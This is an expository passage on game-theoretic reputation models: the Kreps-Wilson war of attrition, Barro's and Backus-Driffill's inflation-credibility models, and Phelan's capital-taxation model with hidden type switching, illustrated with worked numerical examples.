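A single rival with N chances to enter would face the same equilibrium as N separate rivals, as long as the incumbent knows the rival's payoffs. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the incumbent doesn't know them. With probability ν₀ the rival is strong, meaning that its b is above 1, so it profits from entering even if the incumbent fights. A rival that stays out reveals that it is weak, just as an incumbent that acquiesces reveals that it is strategic. A weak rival therefore has a reason to keep entering and taking losses, hoping that the incumbent will give up first.

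Game theorists call such a contest a war of attrition. Kreps and Wilson solve it in continuous time because solving it stage by stage is very tedious. Let t be the time left. While both sides keep fighting, a strategic incumbent loses 1 per unit of time and a weak rival loses 1 − b. If the rival gives up, the incumbent earns a total of a × t over the rest of the game. If the incumbent gives up, the rival earns b × t.

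Here too, each player must give up at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between giving up and holding on a little longer. The incumbent loses 1 per unit of time by holding on, so the rival must give up at a rate of 1/(at). The rival loses 1 − b per unit of time, so the incumbent must give up at a rate of (1 − b)/(bt). In the running example, these rates are 1/(2t) for the rival and 1/t for the incumbent.

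A player looks stronger when it might have given up but didn't, and its reputation grows in proportion to the rate at which the other side expected it to give up. The incumbent's reputation therefore grows twice as fast as the rival's in percentage terms. Both reputations must reach 1 at the same moment, because a weak player gives up as soon as it is certain that its opponent is strong. The two reputations must therefore lie on the curve μ = ν², where μ is the incumbent's reputation and ν is the rival's, so an incumbent at 0.09 is evenly matched with a rival at 0.3. The incumbent can match the rival with a lower reputation because it has more to win relative to what it loses by fighting.

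The starting reputations will rarely lie on the curve, so one side, if weak, usually has to give up immediately with high probability. Suppose both reputations start at 0.1. On the curve, a reputation of 0.1 for the incumbent corresponds to 0.32 for the rival, so the rival is at a disadvantage. A weak rival stays out immediately with probability 0.76, which is just enough for entry to raise its reputation to 0.32. If the rival enters, the war of attrition begins, and any weak player has given up by the time a tenth of the period is left. If both are still fighting then, both are strong. Over a game of length T, a strategic incumbent expects a payoff of 1.37T, compared with 2T if it knew the rival was weak.

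Suppose the incumbent's starting reputation is reduced to one in a thousand, while the rival's stays at one in ten. The incumbent would need a reputation of one in a hundred to match its rival, so it is the one that must concede. The rival enters for certain, and a strategic incumbent gives up at once about 90% of the time. Its expected payoff is 0, even though the same small doubt would protect it against a long line of known rivals.

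The war of attrition requires doubt on both sides and two players who both care about future rounds. Suppose instead that the incumbent meets a series of rivals who each play once and are either all strong or all weak. The first rival has little reason to pretend to be strong, so if it is weak it nearly always stays out. A strategic incumbent will quite often fight the first few entrants to deter weak rivals from entering.

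Continuous time also introduces equilibria that have no counterpart in a game with separate stages. Kreps and Wilson defend their equilibrium as the limit of play as the stages get shorter, though they say they have not checked every detail of the argument.

*Reputational Spillovers* (2026) extends this kind of contest to a player who bargains with two opponents at once. Both opponents know that the player is the same type in each dispute. If the player gives way in one dispute while both are open, it reveals that it isn't committed to holding out, and both disputes end immediately. So after the first moment, the player never concedes in just one dispute.

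### What the result depends on

Kreps and Wilson admit that their model makes reputation unusually easy to lose, and they suspect that this fragility is part of the reason reputation is so powerful. If the incumbent acquiesces once, its reputation falls to zero and it loses everything it could still have earned. That loss depends on the game having a known end date, which lets Selten's backward induction apply to the remaining markets once everyone knows that the incumbent is strategic. In an endless game, the incumbent's loss from acquiescing would depend on which equilibrium people expected.

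Deterrence is possible without an end date, as the trigger strategy showed, but the recursion that gives the exact thresholds and the single equilibrium has to start from one. In endless games, a general lower bound on a patient player's payoff partly substitutes for these results.

Entrants also have to know the incumbent's whole record. Otherwise, they might not learn of a fight meant to deter them, or of a past acquiescence. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a thesis, considers short-run players who sample past periods at random and are less likely to see older ones. If the chance of seeing old periods falls quickly enough, the long-run player does what is best for it in each period. The thesis describes this condition as fairly lax, so the result might cover some ordinary word of mouth. Information from other sources can also weaken deterrence. Dilmé and Kolb find that a long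 horizon no longer protects an incumbent with a low initial reputation if public signals about its type are informative enough and fighting is costly enough.

Deterrence depends on the strong type, which can be extremely rare but must have payoffs substantially different from the strategic type's. Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Reputation Without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, prove that small differences in payoffs have no effect in a broad class of games, however long the game lasts. In the entry game, for example, suppose entrants know that a fight costs the incumbent between 0.9 and 1.1. Every possible incumbent then acquiesces in the last market, so entrant 1 enters it, and Selten's backward induction applies to every earlier market. For deterrence to work, entrants must assign some probability to an incumbent that gains from fighting even when nobody is left to deter.

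The strong type must also keep fighting when challenged. If it sometimes acquiesced, acquiescence would no longer prove that an incumbent was strategic. Dilmé and Kolb point out that adjusting the entry threshold alone would not repair the solution.

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result from such a game by choosing the initial doubt cleverly. In their view "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this", so the choice needs some other basis. In their 1982 companion paper, Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a firm might be strong because it had committed itself to fighting.

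Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, took up that suggestion and let the strong type choose and commit to a response for every market at the start. Entrants see this plan with a small chance of error. The prior is below b, so an entrant would enter if there were only one market. In this version, entrants enter every market and the incumbent never fights.

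Suppose first that entrants can't see the plan, and let market k be the last one in which the strong type has bound itself to fight. After market k nobody fights, so all later entrants come in whatever happens. A strategic incumbent therefore has no reason to fight in market k, and the strong type would include a fight there only if it kept entrant k out. But in the markets before k, a strategic incumbent copies the strong type exactly, because doing so would also keep the next rival out. Entrant k has therefore learned nothing about the incumbent's type. Reputation is still below b and only the strong type would fight, so entrant k enters. Since the fight in market k doesn't prevent entry, the strong type would drop it from the plan. The same reasoning applies to the fight before it, and so on until none are left.

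Letting entrants see the plan with occasional errors doesn't help. In equilibrium they already know which plan the strong type chooses, so if they see a different one, they attribute it to error. A strong type that switched to a tougher plan would therefore not change their beliefs. Adolph and Wolfstetter rule out plans that involve random choices. In a related game with no uncertainty about types, allowing such plans creates further equilibria, including one in which commitment keeps its value.

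## How a small doubt holds down inflation: Barro's 1986 model

Barro used Kreps and Wilson's method to study a policymaker who controls inflation from date 0 to a final date T that everyone knows. With probability μ₀ the policymaker is a commitment type, who has bound themselves to zero inflation at every date. Otherwise the policymaker is strategic. Both types, like the public, want to minimize the discounted sum of the loss gπ²/2 − h(π − πᵉ). The types differ only in their ability to bind themselves, so Barro need not explain why their preferences would differ. He would still have preferred a theory based on institutions to one based on the officeholder's traits.

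Barro uses a discount rate r, so a loss one period from now counts δ = 1/(1 + r) as much as a loss today. The running example has r = 0.1, which makes δ about 0.91, with T = 10, μ₀ = 0.1 and, as before, h/g = 10%.

At any date, a strategic policymaker chooses either zero inflation, to look like a commitment type, or 10%, the rate with the lowest loss for that date. Any nonzero rate reveals their type, so they gain nothing by choosing one other than 10%. After they inflate, their reputation drops to 0. The public then expects 10% at every later date and the policymaker chooses it, because the known last date rules out any better outcome once everyone knows the type.

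Let s be the probability that a strategic policymaker with a clean record delivers zero inflation. Inflation is 10% only if the policymaker is strategic and stops imitating, so expected inflation is (h/g)(1 − μ)(1 − s).

### Cheating today or tomorrow

At date T, a strategic policymaker inflates because there are no later expectations to protect. At earlier dates, the policymaker may randomize between inflating today and waiting one more date, but only if both give the same total loss. Losses are in units of h²/g, and x is expected inflation as a fraction of h/g, so with h/g = 10%, x = 0.45 means 4.5%. The losses from the two options are then as follows.

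| | Loss today | Loss tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Inflate today | x today − 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Imitate today, inflate tomorrow | x today | x tomorrow − 1/2 |

From the day after tomorrow the loss is 1/2 per date in both cases, so those dates cancel. Today's expected inflation cancels too, because with this loss function a surprise is worth 1/2 whatever people expect. What remains is

1/2 = (1 − x tomorrow)/(1 + r).

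The left side is the gain from cheating today, and the right side is the discounted gain from still having a clean record tomorrow. Solving for x gives an expected inflation rate of

πᵉ = ((1 − r)/2)(h/g),

or 4.5% in the example. At that rate, a policymaker who cheats tomorrow with a clean record has a loss of −0.05 for the date, while one who has already cheated has a loss of 0.5. The difference is 0.55, which is worth exactly 0.5 today.

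If r is 1 or more, the strategic policymaker never does better by waiting than by cheating now, even if the public would expect zero inflation tomorrow, and so inflates from the start. An r of 1 corresponds to a δ of 1/2, the same limit that applied to zero inflation under the threat of permanent distrust.

### From imitation to inflation

When expected inflation is 4.5%, the chance of 10% inflation is 0.45 and the chance of zero is 0.55, or (1 + r)/2 in general. By Bayes' rule, zero inflation divides reputation by 0.55, which nearly doubles it. At the last date only a commitment type delivers zero inflation, so the chance of zero equals the policymaker's reputation, which must therefore be 0.55. One date earlier it must be 0.55 × 0.55, and so on back:

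μ at date t = ((1 + r)/2)^(T + 1 − t).

This gives reputations of 0.55 at date 10, 0.30 at date 9, 0.17 at date 8 and 0.09 at date 7. The policymaker starts with a reputation of 0.1, which is above the value for date 7 but below the value for date 8, so mixing starts at date 7. Until then, a strategic policymaker imitates for certain, expected inflation is zero, and reputation stays at 0.1 because both types behave identically.

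At date 7, reputation has to rise only from 0.1 to 0.166, so the chance of zero inflation is 0.1/0.166, or about 0.60, and expected inflation is 4.0%. The table shows the path while inflation stays at zero. Its last column gives the number of policymakers who first inflate at each date, out of an initial 100, of whom 10 are committed.

| Date | Reputation | Strategic type delivers zero with probability | Chance of zero, both types | Expected inflation | First inflate, out of 100 |
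|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 4.0% | 40 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 4.5% | 27 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 4.5% | 15 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 4.5% | 8 |

For these values, a table in Barro's paper gives two mixing dates, but his formula for the starting date gives three (7, 8 and 9). The number of mixing dates is the ratio of log 0.1 to log 0.55, which is 3.85, rounded up to 4, minus 1. Barro rounded the ratio down in the table, so this entry and several others are one date short.

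As in the entry game, the number of exposed dates depends on the prior, not on the length of the game. Counting the last date, there are four exposed dates if the prior is one in ten, 12 if it is one in a thousand and 24 if it is one in a million. The total discounted loss therefore approaches zero for both types as the horizon lengthens.

With a short horizon and a very small prior, there is no first phase. In the example this happens if μ₀ is below 0.55¹⁰, or about 1 in 400. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the public expects 9.6% inflation at date 0, and a strategic policymaker inflates immediately with probability 0.96. If μ₀ is above 0.55, there is no mixing, and a strategic policymaker imitates with certainty through date 9 and inflates at date 10.

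A less patient policymaker starts to mix earlier, but expected inflation during the mixing is lower. If r is 0.25, mixing starts at date 6, and expected inflation from date 7 is 3.75% instead of 4.5%. It is lower because a policymaker who discounts the future more heavily needs a larger reward for waiting, and the only reward available is lower expected inflation in the next period.

### Forecasts in place of randomising entrants

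The thresholds in Barro's model are powers of (1 + r)/2, which does not depend on the public's payoffs, whereas those in the entry game are powers of b, the rival's payoff from unopposed entry. Near the end of the entry game, rivals randomize between entering and staying out, and they stay out just often enough to offset the incumbent's loss from a fight.

Price setters have no reason to mix. Each wants the most accurate forecast, and when inflation will be either 0 or 10%, that is the probability-weighted average. Unlike a decision to enter, a forecast can take any value in between, so a forecast of 4.5% for tomorrow can make the strategic policymaker indifferent today, just as the rival's mixing made the incumbent indifferent. For that forecast to be correct, the policymaker must mix tomorrow with exactly the probability that makes average inflation 4.5%.

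The public must never be able to check the probability the policymaker used, even afterwards. Only a strategic policymaker mixes, so anyone who saw the mixing would know the policymaker's type, whatever inflation turned out to be.

The policymaker is also tested more often than the incumbent in the entry game. When a rival stays out near the end of that game, the incumbent's reputation doesn't change. The policymaker must choose inflation at every date, so once mixing starts, reputation either rises to the next step or falls to zero.

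Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Inflation and Reputation*, had already applied Kreps and Wilson's analysis to monetary policy, and Barro's starting date for mixing corresponds to theirs. But in their model the public randomises between only two values for expected inflation, zero and the discretionary rate, as entrants randomise between entering and staying out in the entry game. With the numbers used here, the public would have to expect zero inflation 55% of the time and 10% inflation the rest of the time to keep the policymaker indifferent.

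Barro objects that a variable restricted to two values cannot be expected inflation. Suppose inflation is equally likely to be 0 or 10%. Someone trying to minimize the average squared error would forecast 5%, and would choose 0 or 10% only if 5% were not allowed.

In a companion paper, *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (1985), Backus and Driffill let both sides randomize and learn about each other. The public then has a reputation of its own, like the single rival in Kreps and Wilson's second model. Barro accepts that this might suit a trade union that bargains over wages for the whole economy, but not a public made up of many independent people. Surprise inflation helps in these models only because of existing distortions, and Barro also sees no clear reason why a private sector able to act collectively would leave them in place.

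### Credibility rises but expected inflation does not fall

Between dates 8 and 10 the policymaker's reputation rises from 0.17 to 0.55, yet expected inflation stays at 4.5%. Barro found this puzzling, and discouraging for anyone who hoped that a good record would lower expected inflation.

Each period of zero inflation makes it more likely that the policymaker is committed, but a strategic policymaker who has lasted this long is also more likely to inflate next. These two effects on expected inflation must cancel exactly because of the policymaker's incentives. Suppose people would expect only 3% tomorrow after zero inflation today. Waiting would then be worth 0.7/1.1, or 0.64, which is more than the 0.5 from cheating. Every strategic policymaker would wait, so people would learn nothing from zero inflation today and the policymaker's reputation could not rise.

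If people were going to expect 6% inflation tomorrow, waiting would be worth only 0.36, so every strategic policymaker would inflate today. Anyone who didn't would have to be committed, so people would expect zero tomorrow instead of 6%. Reputation can rise gradually only if the forecast is 4.5%. Barro uses the second half of this argument to rule out other equilibria. He needs no further condition on which beliefs are plausible, because his commitment type has no choice to make and any inflation above zero proves that the policymaker is strategic.

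So a clean record late in the term doesn't reduce expected inflation. Doubt about the policymaker's type holds down inflation earlier, at dates 0 to 6, when the public expects zero inflation and both types deliver it.

To check whether the result depended on his simple loss function, Barro added a term for the harm done by wrong forecasts, (c/2)(π − πᵉ)². A surprise now helps only if it is not too large, and the policymaker's best inflation rate rises with expected inflation. Expected inflation can now vary, but it fluctuates around a fixed level and has no tendency to fall. If c is half of g, for example, that level is about 4.1%, and each departure from it is followed by one in the opposite direction that is a little over half as large. Barro conjectured that more complicated loss functions would give much the same result.

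Rogoff instead changed the types of policymaker. In Barro's model, the penalty for breaking the promise is either zero or so large that a policymaker would never consider it. Rogoff lets the penalty take any value in a range. The public knows the range but not the individual policymaker's penalty. Policymakers no longer have to randomize between keeping the promise and breaking it. Those with the lowest penalties inflate first, those with higher penalties hold out longer, and some never inflate.

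Expected inflation then rises during the period when the policymaker might give way. A higher forecast makes it less attractive to keep the promise for another date, so the forecast has to rise before policymakers with higher costs will give way. With r = 0.1, a last date of 10 and a range in which one policymaker in ten would never inflate, Rogoff's equations give expected inflation of 2.8% at date 7, then 4.7%, 4.8% and 4.9% at dates 8 to 10. As Rogoff says, the exactly constant forecast comes from having only two types. The change is small, though, and expected inflation rises when one might hope that credibility would lower it.

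Rogoff's version also addresses the objection that no central bank decides whether to inflate by tossing a coin. The policymaker's decision depends on a cost that outsiders don't know, so it only looks random to them. But in this version the equilibrium may no longer be unique. If even the most reluctant policymakers have a choice, and the horizon is long enough, there may be another equilibrium in which the public expects 10% inflation from the start and keeps expecting it until those policymakers give in and produce it.

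### What the committed policymaker pays

From date 7 a committed policymaker keeps inflation at zero while the public expects 4% or more. Inflation is therefore lower than expected at each of the last four dates, which does harm in this model. Barro suggests that the harm might take the form of a recession or higher taxes that discourage work. Backus and Driffill likewise use their model to explain why attempts to reduce inflation may cause a recession. The committed policymaker "bites the bullet", in Barro's phrase, until the end without any fall in expected inflation.

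A strategic policymaker follows the same path for a while, then inflates and so avoids part of the loss. The total losses below follow from Barro's equations and are discounted to date 0, in units of h²/g. For comparison, the loss over the same 11 dates is 3.57 under discretion and 0 when the public fully believes a commitment.

| | μ₀ = 0.1 | μ₀ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed policymaker | 0.78 | 0.52 |
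| Strategic policymaker | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Average, weighted by the chance of each type | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Both types of policymaker have lower losses when the public thinks commitment is more likely. For any given prior, though, the loss is lower if the policymaker turns out to be strategic. The public shares the policymaker's loss, so people are best off when many potential policymakers are committed but the one they get is strategic. The strategic policymaker creates one burst of surprise inflation while expectations are still moderate, and in this model the benefit of that surprise outweighs the harm from the higher inflation that follows.

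This result depends on the assumptions that surprise inflation benefits everyone and that the committed policymaker keeps inflation at zero even when the public doesn't fully believe it will stay there. Barro pointed out that zero may no longer be the best rate to commit to when the public has doubts, and he left open what the best rate would be.

The model also predicts that the public will overestimate inflation every time a policymaker keeps it at zero during the mixing dates. People are allowing for a burst of inflation that could come but doesn't, though an observer who saw only those dates might conclude that they were forecasting badly. Economists call this the peso problem, after fixed exchange rates that hold for years before collapsing as traders expected.

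Barro expects inflation forecasts for a large number of policymakers to show many small errors in one direction and a few large ones in the other. The imbalance depends on r. With r = 0.1, inflation is 4.5 points below the forecast with probability 0.55 and 5.5 points above it with probability 0.45, which is nearly even. With r = 0.5, it is 2.5 points below with probability 0.75 and 7.5 points above with probability 0.25, much closer to the pattern he describes.

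### How long is a term?

The simplest reading of T is the policymaker's last date in office. The model then produces something like a political cycle, as Backus and Driffill noted in passing. Someone forecasting at date 0, before seeing how the policymaker behaves, would predict average inflation of zero up to date 6, then 4.0%, 6.7%, 8.2% and 9.0%. Output shows no such pattern on average, because booms under strategic policymakers cancel out recessions under committed ones.

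Rogoff doubts this reading. Governments seem to distort policy most when seeking re-election, but Barro's policymaker does so when leaving for good. A policymaker who cares about the public's welfare should also care what happens after the term ends. If the last central banker turned out to be strategic, people will probably suspect the next one too, unless they are very sure what share of candidates are committed. Rogoff can imagine rulers who want only the revenue from printing money while in power, but such rulers seldom have fixed terms.

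Barro thought that interpreting T as the term of office might be too narrow. T could instead measure how long a difference between policymakers lasts, since a policymaker who can make commitments now may not always be able to. This makes a long horizon more plausible, but it is harder to see why everyone would know in advance when the difference will disappear.

The starting reputation, μ₀, is the other number the model takes as given. Rogoff calls it a free parameter and would like a theory of how it develops from one policymaker to the next. Its value matters only moderately in the example, since doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 delays the mixing from date 7 to date 8. A delay of one date matters more when the term is short. A policymaker with only four dates in office is certain to imitate at one date if μ₀ is 0.2 and at none if it is 0.1.

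## How lost trust is rebuilt under capital taxation: Phelan's model

In Barro's model, as in Kreps and Wilson's, a long-run player that breaks its promise once never regains its reputation. Governments that have seized property or repudiated debts do regain some trust, though usually slowly. Phelan explains this by changing one assumption. In his model, the government can switch type without households noticing.

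At the start of each period, a committed government replaces a strategic one with probability ε, and a strategic government replaces a committed one with probability λ. Households see only tax rates, not these replacements. The game has no last period. The running example adds ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.05 to the earlier tax game and keeps δ at 0.9. As before, a household produces if the chance of confiscation is at most 0.6.

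Rogoff wanted a theory of where a policymaker's starting reputation comes from. Phelan's model supplies part of one by letting the government switch between strategic and committed types. A confiscation proves that the government was strategic, so the government's reputation in the next period is ε, the chance that a committed government has since replaced the strategic one.

### When the type is fixed

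Suppose first that ε and λ are both zero. A strategic government that confiscates gets 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, because households then know its type permanently and never produce again. If it taxes at 25% forever, it collects 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5. It therefore imitates a committed government forever, and all households produce from the first period.

This works for any starting reputation above zero, even one in a million, provided that δ is above 3/4. The same limit applied to permanent distrust in the game without hidden types, but households had to settle on that punishment. Here the punishment follows from what households learn from a confiscation and from the Markov restriction. The game has no last period, so the government never starts to mix, and households never learn which type they face.

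### Why neither simple pattern survives switching

With switching, always confiscating is not an equilibrium strategy for a strategic government. If it were, the government's reputation after a confiscation would be 0.02, so households would expect another with probability 0.98 and produce nothing. The government could then set the normal tax rate without losing revenue. Households would take that rate as proof of a committed government, and its reputation would jump to 0.95, the chance that a committed government stays committed. Everyone would then produce, and the strategic government could confiscate everything. It would therefore do better to set the normal rate for one period first. The argument requires households to see a tax rate even when nobody produces. Phelan expects it to carry over to a benevolent government like Chari and Kehoe's.

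Now suppose that a strategic government always set the normal rate, even right after a confiscation. Households would produce in every period, whatever had happened before. A confiscation would bring in an extra 0.75 without reducing later revenue, so the government would confiscate.

Households cannot fix this by threatening never to trust the government again. As Mailath and Samuelson explain using a simplified version of the model, the first good action after a betrayal would persuade households that a committed type had taken over. They would then trust the government again, and a strategic type would take advantage of that.

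### How the two sides keep each other indifferent

After a confiscation, then, some households must produce and others must not. They will split this way only if producing and not producing are equally good for them, which requires the chance of confiscation to be exactly 0.6. Only strategic governments confiscate, so a strategic government must confiscate with probability 0.6/(1 − μ), where μ is the government's reputation. When μ is 0.02, this probability is 0.61.

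If the government sets the normal rate instead, Bayes' rule divides its reputation by 0.4, the overall chance of seeing that rate. The type may then switch, so reputation at the start of the next period is

0.95 × μ/0.4 + 0.02 × (1 − μ/0.4) = 0.02 + 2.325μ.

Starting from 0.02, this gives 0.067, 0.175 and 0.426. The last value is above 0.4, the cutoff at which households would produce even if every strategic government confiscated.

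To find how many households produce, compare two plans for a strategic government. It can confiscate both today and tomorrow, or tax normally today and confiscate tomorrow. Either way, its reputation is back at 0.02 the day after. Waiting costs it 0.75 for each household producing today. In return, more households produce tomorrow than would produce straight after a confiscation. The government weights that gain by δ(1 − ε) = 0.882, because it may not survive until tomorrow. It is indifferent if

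0.75 × share today = 0.882 × (share tomorrow − share straight after a confiscation).

The share must reach 1 after three clean periods, which happens only if it starts at 0.31. It rises to 0.58 after the first clean period and 0.81 after the second.

Once everyone produces, another period without confiscation cannot raise production. If a strategic government waits, it can seize 0.69 more tomorrow than if it confiscates today. That extra amount is worth 0.61 today, which is less than the 0.75 the government gains by confiscating immediately, so it confiscates with certainty.

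| Clean periods since the last confiscation | Reputation | Share producing | Strategic government confiscates with probability | Chance of confiscation, both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 4 or more | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

Phelan proves that no other Markov perfect equilibrium exists. The share producing straight after a confiscation can be neither 0 nor 1, by the two arguments above. Households must therefore be indifferent, which fixes the probability of confiscation and so the reputation after one clean period. At that reputation the share again cannot be 0, because the government would then be worse off than straight after a confiscation and would have had no reason to hold back. The share cannot be 1 either, because a strategic government would then need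 an even larger reward for holding back again, and the share cannot rise above 1. The same reasoning applies after each clean period until reputation passes 0.4.

The game need not begin just after a confiscation. The share of households that produce at the start depends on how many periods without confiscation it would take to raise the starting reputation above 0.4. From any reputation between about 0.06 and 0.16 it would take two, so 58% of households produce. If the government's type were fixed, a starting reputation of 0.1 would bring full production for ever, but in Phelan's model there is a 60% chance of confiscation in the first period at that reputation.

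### Erratic betrayal, gradual recovery and repeat offenders

Phelan draws three predictions from this equilibrium and says they loosely fit experience, though he doesn't test them against data. In the 2001 version, he made only the first two and presented them as features of policy in less developed countries.

Governments betray trust erratically, and even in countries that often break promises, taxes or exchange rates may be stable for long periods between upheavals. In the example, a strategic government that has just confiscated sets the normal tax rate in the next period 39% of the time, although nothing about the economy has changed.

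Trust recovers gradually, at least if it is measured by the share of households that produce. That share rises because the government needs a larger reward for holding back when there is more to seize. Households do not feel safer over the first three periods, because the risk of confiscation stays at 60%.

The growing temptation to betray also explains why trust rises here while expected inflation stayed constant in Barro's model. In Barro's model, a surprise was worth 1/2 at every date, so the same expected inflation was always enough to make waiting worthwhile. In the tax game, a surprise is worth 0.75 for each household that produces, so the temptation grows as trust returns. Mailath and Samuelson's version confirms this. In their model, a firm chooses between high and low effort, and it saves the same amount by shirking whatever its customers do. After a betrayal, one period of high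 effort brings back all of its customers' business, even though the firm's reputation takes longer to recover.

The third prediction is that governments that have recently betrayed trust are more likely to do so again. In the example, the risk stays near 60% for four periods and then drops to 5%, because any strategic government would have confiscated by then. Only 6.4% of confiscations are followed by three periods in a row without another. Over the long run, the government confiscates in about 46% of periods and everyone produces in about 28%. A household gains 0.10 per period on average, compared with 0.45 if the government could commit.

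Phelan takes the normal tax rate as given, but it affects both the government's gain from confiscating and households' willingness to produce. Raising the rate from 25% to 35% reduces the government's gain to 0.65 per producer, and 34% of households produce straight after a confiscation instead of 31%. But households also keep less of their output, so they tolerate less risk of confiscation, and full recovery takes four periods without confiscation instead of three.

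Lukyanov and Ly (2026), in *Taxing Capital to Protect It*, ask how a government should divide a fixed tax bill between capital and labour when an official might later seize what investors have left. In their model, the official cannot seize tax revenue already collected. When the official randomises between seizing and holding back, a small shift from labour to capital taxes makes seizure less likely, as long as the labour tax is below the rate that would raise the most revenue at a given wage. Investment can also rise, but only if the added safety outweighs both the higher tax and a weaker reward for the official's restraint. The reward weakens because restraint earns less reputation when strategic officials practise it more often.

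### Very rare switches

Phelan lets ε approach zero, with the game starting just after a confiscation, and shows that even very rare switches matter. The table uses his formulas with λ still at 0.05.

| Chance that a strategic government gives way to a committed one | Clean periods before everyone produces | Share producing straight after a confiscation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 0.22 |
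| 1 in a million | 15 | 0.18 |

Recovery takes longer and longer, but the share approaches 1 − 0.75/δ, or one sixth. If everyone knew that the government was strategic and would remain so, the share would be zero. As in the entry game, even the smallest possibility of commitment has a lasting effect, but only if the government is patient. With δ below 3/4, the share falls to zero.

In the limit, reputation is almost always close to zero and the government confiscates in about 60% of periods. A strategic government still averages one sixth per period after a confiscation, two thirds of what it would collect by taxing everyone normally. At δ = 0.99 it averages 0.24, almost its Stackelberg payoff of 0.25, which is in line with Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson's (2012) general result for rare replacements. Households gain almost nothing from the government's reputation, because they are nearly always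 indifferent between producing and not producing.

The discontinuity at zero depends on the Markov restriction. Phelan describes another equilibrium in which households produce nothing for a fixed number of periods after a confiscation, whatever the government does. After that, everyone produces and the strategic government always taxes normally, because another confiscation would restart the distrust. The distrust can last only until repeated periods without confiscation would lift reputation above 0.4, because households would then produce anyway.

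In the running example, the distrust is too short to deter the government. Deterrence would take five periods without production, but three clean periods are enough to lift the government's reputation past the cutoff. If ε is one in a thousand, the distrust can last long enough. As ε falls further, the government's payoff at the start of the distrust approaches zero, just as if everyone knew it was strategic. No output is ever seized in this equilibrium, so Phelan's three predictions depend on the Markov restriction as well as on switching.

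### Switching in other markets

Wiseman (2008), in *Reputation and impermanent types*, studies a chain-store game in which the incumbent switches between a tough type that always fights entry and a weak type that would rather share the market. The incumbent can sustain a reputation for toughness only if types last long enough. Phelan's model similarly requires that a government known to be committed have more than a 40% chance of still being committed in the next period.

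If types are persistent enough and there are many markets, stretches in which rivals enter alternate with stretches in which they stay out, whereas in Kreps and Wilson's model entry occurs only near the end. When nobody enters, rivals learn nothing about the incumbent, but its type may change. With the switching rates of the tax example, the probability that the incumbent is tough would fall from 95% to slightly less than 50% after 16 markets without entry. Wiseman interprets this to mean that a reputation "must be renewed occasionally".

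With infinitely many markets, Wiseman finds an equilibrium in which rivals enter a positive fraction of them, however patient the incumbent is. In the 2006 version, Wiseman stated this result as the incumbent earning less than its Stackelberg payoff. The tax game has no equivalent of a market without entry, where the incumbent has no decision to make, because the government sets a rate every period.

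Lenders can also observe how much a government borrows. In *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2018), a strategic government borrows exactly as a committed one would and reveals itself only by defaulting, at a random time. A strategic government becomes more likely to default the longer it goes without defaulting. Lenders' estimate of the default risk still falls, because the probability that the government is strategic falls even faster. Interest rates decline and debt grows until a "graduation date", by which any strategic government would have defaulted.

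In the tax model, the risk of betrayal stays at 60% before dropping suddenly, whereas in the debt model it falls steadily. Amador and Phelan use this steady decline to explain why countries that defaulted recently pay high interest rates even on small debts. The strategic government's expected payoff, however, does not increase as its reputation improves. *Reputation and Partial Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2023) also lets a government repay part of what it owes. In that model, larger losses for bondholders generally lead to higher interest rates on later borrowing, as they do in the data.

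Switching in all these models is random and unobserved. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study replacement that also serves to select good politicians. When incentives are too weak to discipline opportunists fully, every equilibrium eventually settles on a good politician who exerts effort permanently. In Phelan's model, households can never settle on a government in this way, because even a committed one may later turn strategic.

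### Crises that only the government can see

Phelan acknowledges that trust sometimes falls before a government has betrayed anyone. This does not happen in his model, but he conjectures that it would if people could observe changes in the government's need for money. If a fiscal crisis seemed likely, people would expect confiscation to become more tempting and would trust the government less.

Amador and Phelan's debt model includes a visible shock of this sort. An unexpected fall in a country's income leaves it with too much debt for its reputation, and it may default immediately. A larger shock makes default more likely. If the country doesn't default, its reputation jumps up. The shock can therefore cause a betrayal without a period of declining trust beforehand.

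In *Building Trust in Government*, Acharya, Grillo and Pei (2021) consider crises that citizens cannot see. In normal times their game is Phelan's tax game. In a crisis, both sides want high taxes, because without the money the citizen loses l and the government loses k. If the government takes everything, citizens cannot tell whether there was a crisis. They learn of a crisis only if the government fails to deal with it, because nobody invested or because taxes were too low.

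Suppose that one period in ten is a crisis, that l and k are both 1, and that everyone knows the government is strategic. If citizens could observe crises, a patient government could earn 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 per period on average. If they can't, every high tax must reduce the government's later payoffs by at least 0.75, or it would confiscate in normal times too. The government takes this loss even when the crisis is real, so it can earn at most 0.225 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.15, and citizens invest at most 77% of the time.

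If crises came twice as often, citizens would invest at most 63% of the time. If instead the government's loss from a crisis without funds doubled, the figure would rise to 82%, because the government would have more to lose from distrust. The government's best payoff would stay at 0.15, and society as a whole would be worse off. When the government loses little from crises, frequent ones can make trust impossible. For example, if k is 0.1 and crises occur in 29% of periods, nobody ever invests.

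Acharya and colleagues then add a small chance that the government is benevolent and sets high taxes only in a crisis. Types are permanent, but a reputation can still recover because a high tax no longer proves that the government is strategic. When a strategic government confiscates as often as it can while citizens still invest, a high tax divides the odds that it is benevolent by about 7, and each low tax multiplies them by about 3.4. A patient strategic government can therefore repeatedly run down and restore its reputation. Its best payoff rises from 0.15 to 0.43, and in one equilibrium citizens invest about 89% of the time.

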